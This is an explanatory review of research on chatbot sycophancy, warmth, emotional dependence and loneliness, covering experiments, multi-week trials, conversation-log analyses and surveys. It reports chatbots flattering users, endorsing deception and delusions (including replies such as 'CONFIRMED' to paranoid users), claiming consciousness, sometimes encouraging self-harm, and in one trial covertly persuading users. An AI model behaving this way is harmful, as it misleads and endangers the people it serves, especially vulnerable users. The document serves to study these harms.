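Agreeing with users made a chatbot seem less authentic if it also complimented them, but more authentic if its tone was neutral. One participant called the version that complimented and agreed a "yes man" and found it insincere. Another, whose neutral chatbot had been instructed to agree with him, thought it agreed because "I was making good points", not because of its programming.

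The overall effect on trust is less clear. Sun and Wang estimated how much perceived authenticity changed trust, but did not report a direct comparison of trust in the four versions. They also found influences in other directions. Compliments made the chatbot feel more like a social companion, which went with greater trust. Agreement made people less irritated and resistant, which went with greater trust in the chatbot's competence.

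The difference in tone was also slight. When participants rated how complimentary the chatbots were, the complimentary one scored 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81, although the two had very different instructions. Perhaps a chatbot that listens politely to someone's opinion seems complimentary anyway. Because the difference was so small, the finding that compliments undermine agreement needs to be replicated.

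Overall, the conversations did not significantly change people's opinions of driverless cars. Of the people who used the neutral, adaptive chatbot, 73% kept their initial opinion or became more extreme, the highest share for any of the chatbots, compared with 57% for the neutral, consistent one. Sun and Wang did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, agreement would keep people at their initial opinion, which is harmful only if that opinion is wrong.

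### Advice that takes the user's side

The largest experiments on agreement concern personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared how often 11 AI models and people affirmed users' actions. The models did so 49% more often, even when the user described deception, illegal acts or other harm. This figure is relative, so if people approved of 40 actions in 100, the models would approve of about 60.

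Schneier quotes a typical example in *AI Chatbots and Trust*. A user asked about having pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that this, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The reply contained no emojis or compliments, and its measured language could easily pass for an impartial opinion.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, registering their analysis plans before seeing the results. After a single interaction with a sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they had been right in a conflict and less willing to take responsibility or repair it. A later study using the same kinds of measures asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened."

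Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its responses more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. According to Schneier, they could not tell the sycophantic responses from the balanced ones and considered both equally neutral. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep their assistants sycophantic.

An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests how this happens. The sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Suppose a widower has stopped speaking to his sister because she sold their mother's piano. A balanced reply might ask whether she needed the money, while a sycophantic one would discuss only how hurt he must feel. He could end up less willing to call her even if every sentence he read was true.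 This resembles the simulated chatbot that misled people by choosing which facts to report.

Refusing to apologise isn't always a mistake. A woman whose nephew has stolen from her may be right to think he should make the first move. But the chatbot has heard only one side, and a sycophantic chatbot will support whichever side it hears. If the sister asked the same chatbot, it would probably tell her she was right to sell the piano.

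The experiments also measured only what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. The word "dependence" in the title is stronger than the evidence supports. A wish to return after one conversation might lead to dependence, but people also want to return to services that helped them.

### Agreement that people see through

Agreement can also reduce trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a language model. Some had a model that agreed with factual errors, and they chose to trust it only 58% of the time. They reported less trust in it after the task than before, whereas trust rose in the comparison group. This is probably because people can check facts. A chatbot that agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia will lose credibility when the user looks it up, but the user can't look up who was right in a quarrel.

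This suggests that sycophancy is most dangerous when users cannot easily find out that the assistant is wrong. This can happen with medical questions, even though they have correct answers, because someone whose assistant agrees with her may see no reason to call a pharmacist.

Users who recognise sycophancy may still be influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used the outcomes from Cheng and colleagues' experiments to test labels warning people about sycophancy. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but not how much it influenced their view of a conflict. Here too, trust and influence can change separately, so a drop in reported trust does not prove that a safeguard has worked.

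### Why agreement has a steadier effect than tone

The table compares the main results. "No clear change" means that the researchers could not distinguish the difference from chance.

| Experiment | What varied | Effect on reported trust | Effect on judgment or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Praise and emojis | No clear change | Less persuasion in one comparison; no clear change in decisions |
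| Yazan and colleagues, factual questions | Praise, emojis and emotional words | Not compared | More agreement with wrong answers, and probably with right ones |
| Pak and colleagues | Polite phrases | No clear change | Fewer false answers accepted |
| Sun and Wang | Compliments and agreement | Depended on the combination | No clear change in opinions |
| Cheng and colleagues | Agreement | Higher | Surer of being right, less willing to repair a conflict |
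| *Flattering to Deceive* | Agreement with factual errors | Lower | Less reliance on the model |

Neither tone nor agreement affects trust in a consistent way. But agreement, unlike tone, has fairly consistently made people more confident in their own views. This happened in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in the number puzzle, and in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann.

One reason may be that agreement, unlike a friendly tone, looks like evidence. A smiling emoji has no bearing on whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, so the woman can easily ignore it. If the assistant says she is right, she seems to have a second opinion, but she cannot tell how readily it would have agreed with the opposite view. Excessive praise, however, is visible in the reply itself, which may be why some participants became suspicious of it.

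This would also explain why sycophancy could be more harmful in a neutral tone than with compliments. If Sun and Wang are right, a company that removed an assistant's flattery but left it just as ready to agree might make it more convincing, while anyone who judged it by its tone would think it had improved.

However, this comparison between tone and agreement is not quite fair. Researchers tested agreement by changing the substance of the advice, but tested tone by adding a few emojis or polite phrases, often against a "neutral" assistant that people already found fairly warm. Cheng and colleagues also asked about personal conflicts, in which people badly want to be right, while most of the tone experiments used quiz questions or an imaginary city. A friendly tone might matter much more to someone who is frightened or in pain.

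A better experiment would give people a sympathetic or a plain assistant that either corrected or endorsed their mistaken belief, and record what they did. It would need a subject that participants cared about and an obvious difference in warmth. Until someone runs it, the evidence suggests that light friendliness has no reliable effect on how people use an assistant's answers, but it doesn't show that emotional warmth is harmless. Warmth could also do harm indirectly, since training a model to be warm can make it more likely to endorse false beliefs.

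### Few older or vulnerable participants

These experiments included few older people. The average age was about 41 in the flood experiment, 46 in *The Decision to Verify* and 35 in Sun and Wang's study, whose oldest participant was 69. Pak and colleagues tested nobody over 23. *The Decision to Verify* included people up to age 78, but participants had to install a browser extension, and most of those who started the survey gave up at that point. Those who continued were probably more comfortable with computers than average.

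None of these four experiments recruited people because they were isolated, ill or cognitively impaired, and none reported separately how tone affected older participants. In *The Decision to Verify*, older participants tended to be less familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt" (a correlation of −.20), and people less familiar with such terms were less often right when the chatbot was wrong. This is only weak evidence about age, because the correlation is small and, in the flood experiment, people who claimed to know more about AI followed the assistant more often.

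In the 2025 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, "not just vulnerable populations". The results support this for ordinary adults, contrary to the common assumption that only naive or unwell people are susceptible. But they do not show that everyone is equally at risk. People who live alone, for example, have fewer others to contradict the chatbot.

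## Trials lasting weeks: dependence, loneliness and well-being

Dependence takes time to form, so researchers have to follow people who use an assistant repeatedly, and preferably assign them different kinds of assistant at random. Several teams have done this in trials lasting five days to three months. Chatbots that behaved like friends made people somewhat more attached to them, but had no clear effect on loneliness or well-being within a month.

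### Measuring dependence

Dependence has several parts, and each needs its own measure. Questionnaires on emotional dependence measure how much a person needs the chatbot for comfort, while those on problematic use cover signs such as failed attempts to cut down. Researchers can also record time spent, but long hours alone don't show dependence, since a translator may use an assistant all day for work and not miss it at weekends. They can ask people how sad they feel when a conversation ends and how much time they spend with friends and relatives, and can check whether people keep using the chatbot once nobody pays them to.

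These measures can give conflicting results. The widower who no longer rings his sister might not feel sad when a chat ends, because he knows he can start another.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Seven of the eleven authors were at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the results. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

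None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. The engaging voice was the condition closest to a warm manner, so this is some evidence that a pleasant voice does not soon make people dependent. The evidence is not strong, because the trial could easily have missed a small effect. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences between the conditions, but the revised analysis supersedes them.

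People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The amount of use was not randomly assigned, so this finding cannot show that heavy use caused these outcomes. People who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot for longer because of their loneliness. The same problem applies to the finding that people who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, were more dependent on it. Trust might lead to dependence, but people might also come to trust a chatbot they already depend on.

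Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether using one for a month is better or worse than not using one.

### Models steered towards friendship

The trial that comes closest to testing warmth over time, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), did find effects on attachment. The researchers, mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, used activation steering to make Llama-3.1-70B more or less "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, confided in the user and showed an interest in the relationship, while a relationship-avoiding one was cold and formal.

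The researchers could set the strength of this behaviour from −1 (most avoiding) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (most seeking). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five levels. These participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal matters or about government policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation.

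The table gives the average difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
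| Comfort in confiding in it | +2.5 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a dose of +0.5, and people liked the most intense version less. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the typical 2025 model at about +0.28, already fairly near that peak.

Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. A smoker may still want cigarettes long after he stops enjoying them. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth this lead had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, they became sadder at the end of conversations, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. This increase might partly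 reflect the ordinary sadness of finishing something, but it was somewhat steeper with the relationship-seeking models, a difference that the end of the study cannot explain.

The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their model, and 44% did. The odds were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, although assignment to these two groups was not random. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a relationship-seeking model than to a relationship-avoiding one.

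The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they wanted the model more over the month while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between models is more informative. About one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking model instead of an avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

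The relationship-seeking models slightly improved people's mood after each chat, though this effect shrank over the month. They had no discernible effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations), and reported relying on the model 8.6 points more. This difference in reliance was about three times the effect of the model's manner. The topic of conversation may therefore affect dependence more than the assistant's manner does, which is a concern for anyone who turns to it in distress.

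As in the experiment with Robin, coldness may have put people off, which would explain part of each difference. The friendly models also claimed to have feelings and experiences, but an assistant can be warm without doing that. Reliance here means that people said they wanted to discuss problems with the model, acted on its advice or used its information. Kirk and colleagues did not check whether the advice was right.

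### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. All three versions had the same instructions about tone, which kept tone out of the comparison. Over three weeks, participants had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship or what to do about neglecting their sleep.

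People usually prefer to take such problems to friends and family rather than a chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one, which seems to be mainly because people felt understood. Users of the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. The change in attitude is small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether people would eventually stop calling their friends.

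Participants who used the sycophantic version had stronger intentions to act on its advice. The researchers had chosen topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, so this could lead people into mistakes. But the trial did not directly measure overreliance, because the researchers had not given the chatbots a set of wrong answers.

The effects on the main outcomes were no larger among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI at the start. That counts against the common assumption that isolated people are especially susceptible to flattery. The finding may not apply to people with dementia or in a crisis, who were probably rare in this sample.

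### Going without

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI assistants away from 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference remained two weeks after they could use AI again. They also saw more people in person, but they did not work noticeably more or less, and their general well-being did not clearly change.

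These people mostly used AI for practical tasks; 84% named productivity as their most frequent purpose. An assistant may therefore displace human contact because it is useful, whether or not it is warm. About 8% of the two-week group's replies about how their social lives had changed mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

However, participants knew which group they were in, and people who give something up for two weeks may expect to feel better. Afterwards, the two-week group reported using AI less than the other group, but the ChatGPT records some participants shared showed no clear difference. If people overstated how much they had cut down, they may also have overstated how much less lonely they felt. About 30% of participants did not complete the final survey.

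### The case for companions

Supporters of companion chatbots think warmth is what makes them work. *User-Friendly Chatbot to Mitigate the Psychological Stress of Older Adults* describes a chatbot that greeted older people every day during the COVID-19 pandemic and encouraged them to stay active. According to the paper, technology may ease isolation by connecting people to the outside world, providing social support, giving them interesting things to do and building their confidence. Some older people have reported feeling younger after learning to use technology. Replika's marketing promises a "friend who always listens", according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*.

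On this view, critics should compare the chatbot with having no company rather than with a good friend. A chatbot that comforts someone on an evening when nobody else will call has done some good, even if that person is just as lonely the next day.

In the week-long study reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people's loneliness was about a fifth lower after a chat than before it, averaged over the seven days. The chatbot helped more than they had expected. But loneliness also declined over the week in the comparison group. The paper suggests this may be because people found the study's daily check-ins caring and supportive. Without a comparison group, researchers could easily mistake this decline for an effect of the chatbot.

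Longer trials have found less benefit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 who finished the three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Replika users reported wanting company more than word-game players did after the first and second weeks, but not after the third.

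The trial also offers little support for the idea that Replika is unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika in a follow-up four weeks later. But people may give up a companion they never wanted, and those who seek one out could behave differently.

People who wanted company tended to see Replika as more human (a correlation of .40), but loneliness at the start did not predict how human it seemed. This refines the theory that unmet social need makes machines seem human, because a person can be lonely and yet too wary to want company. Older participants also tended to find Replika more human in one statistical model, but that model used 20 predictors for fewer than 80 people, and a more cautious model did not retain age as a predictor.

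UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a University of British Columbia trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Li accepts in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that short chats can bring immediate benefits, which is consistent with the week-long study. A chatbot may therefore relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it over a longer period.

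But new students are surrounded by potential friends, and Guingrich and Graziano's participants were 34 on average. An 85-year-old who rarely leaves her flat might gain more from an AI companion, or lose more if it discouraged the few visits she gets.

### Robots for older people who live alone

Controlled studies of older people are small and have mostly used robots. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Those with the robot improved in loneliness, social isolation and depression compared with those without. In interviews, they described companionship, a restored daily routine and greater confidence in their abilities. This is the most encouraging result for older people, but the study had 30 people in each group and needs repeating.

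Other results in the review are weaker. Fifteen single older people felt less lonely after repeated sessions with LOVOT, a robot pet, but the study had no comparison group. Among users of Hyodol, a robot doll, some groups became a little less lonely and depressed, but the changes could have been due to chance. Researchers also asked 17 older people in London and 8 patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a robot that used a language model. The participants liked the idea of company but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation, privacy and the loss of human contact.

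*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. About half received a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, for four weeks, while the others waited for theirs. The researchers worked at a public institute for the study of ageing, and the company Yukai Engineering makes the robot.

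BOCCO emo reminded people of daily tasks, but human operators and relatives also talked to them through it. If it eased their loneliness, those conversations may be the reason. A later analysis, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, combined both groups' scores from before and after they had the robot, for 67 people in all. That may help to identify who benefits, but it removes the comparison with people who were still waiting for the robot.

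These studies tested whether loneliness eased but not whether users became dependent. A robot that eased loneliness for two months might also become hard to give up, and a widower who used it could be both happier and less inclined to ring his sister. Surveys over longer periods give some reason for concern. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being about a year later, though it did not randomly assign people to use them.

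### Does acquaintance make people less careful?

The longest trial gives some reason to doubt that people gradually stop questioning an assistant they have used for months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid American voters to use it, with a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. For the first four weeks the chatbot behaved normally, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

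The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

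Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could have been chance, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader scale of opinion, the effect of the covert argument was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The covert arguments had less effect than would be expected if familiarity had made people believe whatever the chatbot told them. People who had trusted it during the first four weeks changed their views somewhat more than those who had not, but the difference was well within chance. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many of its arguments but were no more persuaded. Some participants evidently noticed, as those in the covert group were slightly more likely to think that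 the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

The trial by Velez and colleagues weakens the concern about long acquaintance with a chatbot but does not refute it, because participants saw so few arguments. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered one. When basic income did come up, the sentences that named it totalled only about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The woman who asks about ibuprofen is more like someone in the open conversation, because she raises the subject herself and wants an answer. The chatbot in the trial also argued against people's views, whereas a sycophantic assistant would support them. Everyone had the same four weeks to get used to the chatbot, so the trial did not compare long-time users with new ones.

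A shorter trial did test whether people would accept bad suggestions. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had access to either earlier conversations, the person's answers to a long questionnaire, or no personal information. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and became more willing to take its advice.

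After the last session, participants had to suggest new uses for a household object, with help from an AI that offered some impossible ideas. The researchers led participants to believe that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible ideas, so they had a reason to reject the impossible ones. People with a personalised chatbot accepted about as many impossible ideas as the others. Participants whose chatbot had remembered them may have accepted more of the plausible ideas, but that result was exploratory.

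This study provides useful evidence about personalisation, but not about acquaintance or warmth. The researchers gave the task only once, so we don't know whether the same people would have accepted fewer bad ideas on the first day. They also did not vary how friendly the chatbot was.

The table compares the main trials by what they randomised and measured.

| Trial | Participants and length | What varied at random | Measured attachment or dependence? | Measured acceptance of errors? |
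|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, 4 weeks | Voice or text; type of conversation | Yes | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults, 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking; topic; memory | Yes | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 American adults, 3 weeks | Agreement, or no chatbot | Partly: preference for AI advice | No: only intention to follow advice |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 3 weeks | Replika or word games | Partly: continued use | No |
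| Murayama and Takase | 73 lonely older adults, 4 weeks | Robot now or later | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 adults, 5 days | Personalisation | Partly: closeness | Yes |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 American voters, 12 weeks | Covert, open or no persuasion | Partly: wish to keep using it | No: only changes of opinion |

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned older or vulnerable people to assistants that differed in warmth and measured both dependence and acceptance of errors. The worry that a warm assistant gradually makes such people both attached and careless therefore remains untested. Researchers do have methods, developed separately, for varying a chatbot's friendliness, recruiting lonely older people and counting the bad suggestions that users accept.

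## Records of real use, surveys and individual cases

Trials with a few thousand volunteers can easily miss rare harms, and they seldom include people who are very ill, confused or in crisis. Researchers can find such people in records of real conversations, surveys of users and reports of individual cases. But nobody assigned these people to a warm chatbot or a plain one, so it is hard to know how much the chatbot's manner mattered.

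### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic. The paper defines disempowerment as a person coming to believe something false, making moral judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or what they did next, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as Claude confirming a delusion or writing every message that someone sends to a partner.

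AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. One version of Claude set aside irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, so the rates are rough estimates.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for false beliefs. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, of having acted against their own values. Those two rates are probably too low, because they depend on people mentioning the consequences in the same conversation. Someone who fell ill after Claude gave her bad advice about her tablets, for example, might never tell it. Some users who suspected that people were spying on them received replies such as "CONFIRMED"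 and went on to end relationships or send confrontational messages. Others sent relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it.

False beliefs most often arose through sycophancy. Claude seldom invented facts. More often it endorsed what users already suspected, and they built on that endorsement and returned for more of it. This resembles the simulated spirals, in which the chatbot's replies follow the user's opinions. Sharma and colleagues did not grade how warm the replies were, so their results are evidence about agreement rather than tone.

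About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, for example because the user was in an acute crisis. The more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the conversation had the potential to disempower them, and the more often there were signs that it had done so. The same was true of users who were attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority. Attachment and deference to authority were most strongly linked to actual disempowerment.

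This is some of the best evidence that vulnerable people are at greater risk, but part of the link between vulnerability and disempowerment may come from what vulnerable people talk about. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software. People in distress are presumably more likely to discuss relationships than software. The same model also rated vulnerability and disempowerment from the same text, so a long, emotional conversation gave it more opportunities to detect both. The study did not report users' ages.

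Some users seemed severely dependent on Claude. They consulted it before almost everything they did, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. But most users in these conversations still had some support from other people, so isolation does not fully explain their dependence.

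Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average only where there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted or made judgments against their own values. This makes sense, because people can mark an answer down only if they realise something is wrong with it. However, users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

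In these rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the increase took several months. Alternatively, more vulnerable users may have begun to leave ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

### Nineteen people with delusions

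Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied far fewer people in much greater depth in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, many of them through a support group. The histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. One of the 19 died by suicide.

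The researchers drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots wrote, and had a Gemini model apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. In 21.2% of the chatbots' messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious, and in 37.5% they described the user or the user's ideas as having great importance.

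The paper also reports that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (more than 80% in another passage). This figure is hard to interpret because it includes messages in which a chatbot restated what the user had said to show that it understood. Therapists do this too, and it doesn't necessarily involve telling people what they want to hear. The figure for inflated importance is better evidence of flattery.

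Sympathetic replies did not always protect users. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the users' feelings in 66% of these cases, but discouraged self-harm or directed users to help in only 56%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The chatbots also replied inconsistently to the 82 messages about violence towards others, and discouraged violence in only 17% of them.

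*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Moore's conclusion that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. The transcripts support this, as many replies endorsed delusions. But although the study covers a huge number of messages, they come from only 19 users. Moore and colleagues left out histories without signs of delusion, so finding delusions in all 19 was inevitable. They also had no comparison group of people without delusions. If such people receive just as much flattery, flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 became unwell.

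Only four participants gave their age, and they were between 30 and 55. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, though the researchers could not identify the model that nine participants used. The study therefore provides little evidence about older people or current models.

Medical records could help establish how often doctors see such cases. Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large sample of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Psychiatrists see people who are already ill, so these records have the same limitation as the chat histories. They can show that a chatbot was involved in some patients' illness, but not how many of those patients would have become ill without one.

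### Small rates in very large populations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of all ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups may overlap.

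Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that even these small percentages of more than 800 million weekly users are a great many people. The table shows the figures from both companies scaled up.

| What the researchers looked for | What they counted | Rate | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs (Claude) | Conversations | 0.076% | 76,000 a day |
| Severe vulnerability (Claude) | Conversations | About 0.3% | 300,000 a day |
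| Possible heightened attachment (ChatGPT) | Weekly users | 0.15% | 1.2 million a week |
| Possible psychosis or mania (ChatGPT) | Weekly users | 0.07% | 560,000 a week |

The Claude figures are based on an assumed 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues chose to represent a service on the scale of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's users may be quite different from Claude's. The two companies' rates are also not comparable, because one person can have many conversations in a week.

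Rare conditions are difficult to count accurately. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million are unhealthily attached to a chatbot. A detector finds 800 of them, but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 700 people. It would report a rate of 0.15%, but nearly half of the people it flagged would be false positives, and it would have missed 200 real cases. It would report the same rate if nobody was unhealthily attached and it wrongly flagged 0.15% of users. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. There is also no perfect standard to check a detector against, since OpenAI's clinical experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when they judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations.

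A weekly rate also doesn't show how long the problem lasts. If the same people showed signs of attachment every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million, but few of them would have a lasting dependence.

These rates also don't show how much harm chatbots cause. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic, suicidal or desperately lonely, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how these people would have fared without ChatGPT. The figures are still a good reason for companies to take rare failures seriously, because a chatbot that gives dangerous replies to only 1% of the people who show signs of psychosis or mania would be giving them to thousands of people a week.

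### Surveys of older users

Think Global Health reports that nearly eight in ten older Americans have used AI "in some capacity". This could include someone who once asked a smart speaker about the weather as well as someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night. The figure therefore does not show how many older people use chatbots regularly, what they use them for or how much they trust them.

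More specific figures exist for adults in general. Moore and colleagues cite nationally representative surveys of American adults, in which 16% said they had used AI for company and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. An estimated 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. These percentages are not reliable estimates for people over 65, who may use AI quite differently.

Even a good survey of older people's trust in chatbots would not establish how common over-trust is, since that also depends on how reliable the chatbots are. Researchers could learn more by asking people about the last medical question they put to a chatbot, what it answered, whether they checked the answer and what they did. Their doctors could then judge whether the answer was right. Such a survey could still miss the people at greatest risk, since a person with moderate dementia is unlikely to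 complete an online questionnaire or remember the conversation accurately.

### Companionship and well-being

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The survey covered life satisfaction, loneliness and other aspects of well-being, and 237 participants also shared their chat histories. The study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

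Only 11.8% of users said that companionship was their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who shared their chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. Surveys that only ask people why they use a chatbot may therefore greatly underestimate how many use it for company, although some of the companionship conversations were role play.

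People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The difference was larger among those who used it intensively and those who disclosed a lot about themselves. But more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being.

Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers worked, summarised these results by saying that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. The survey does not show this, because it measured well-being and chatbot use at the same time. Low well-being could equally have led people to seek companionship from a chatbot.

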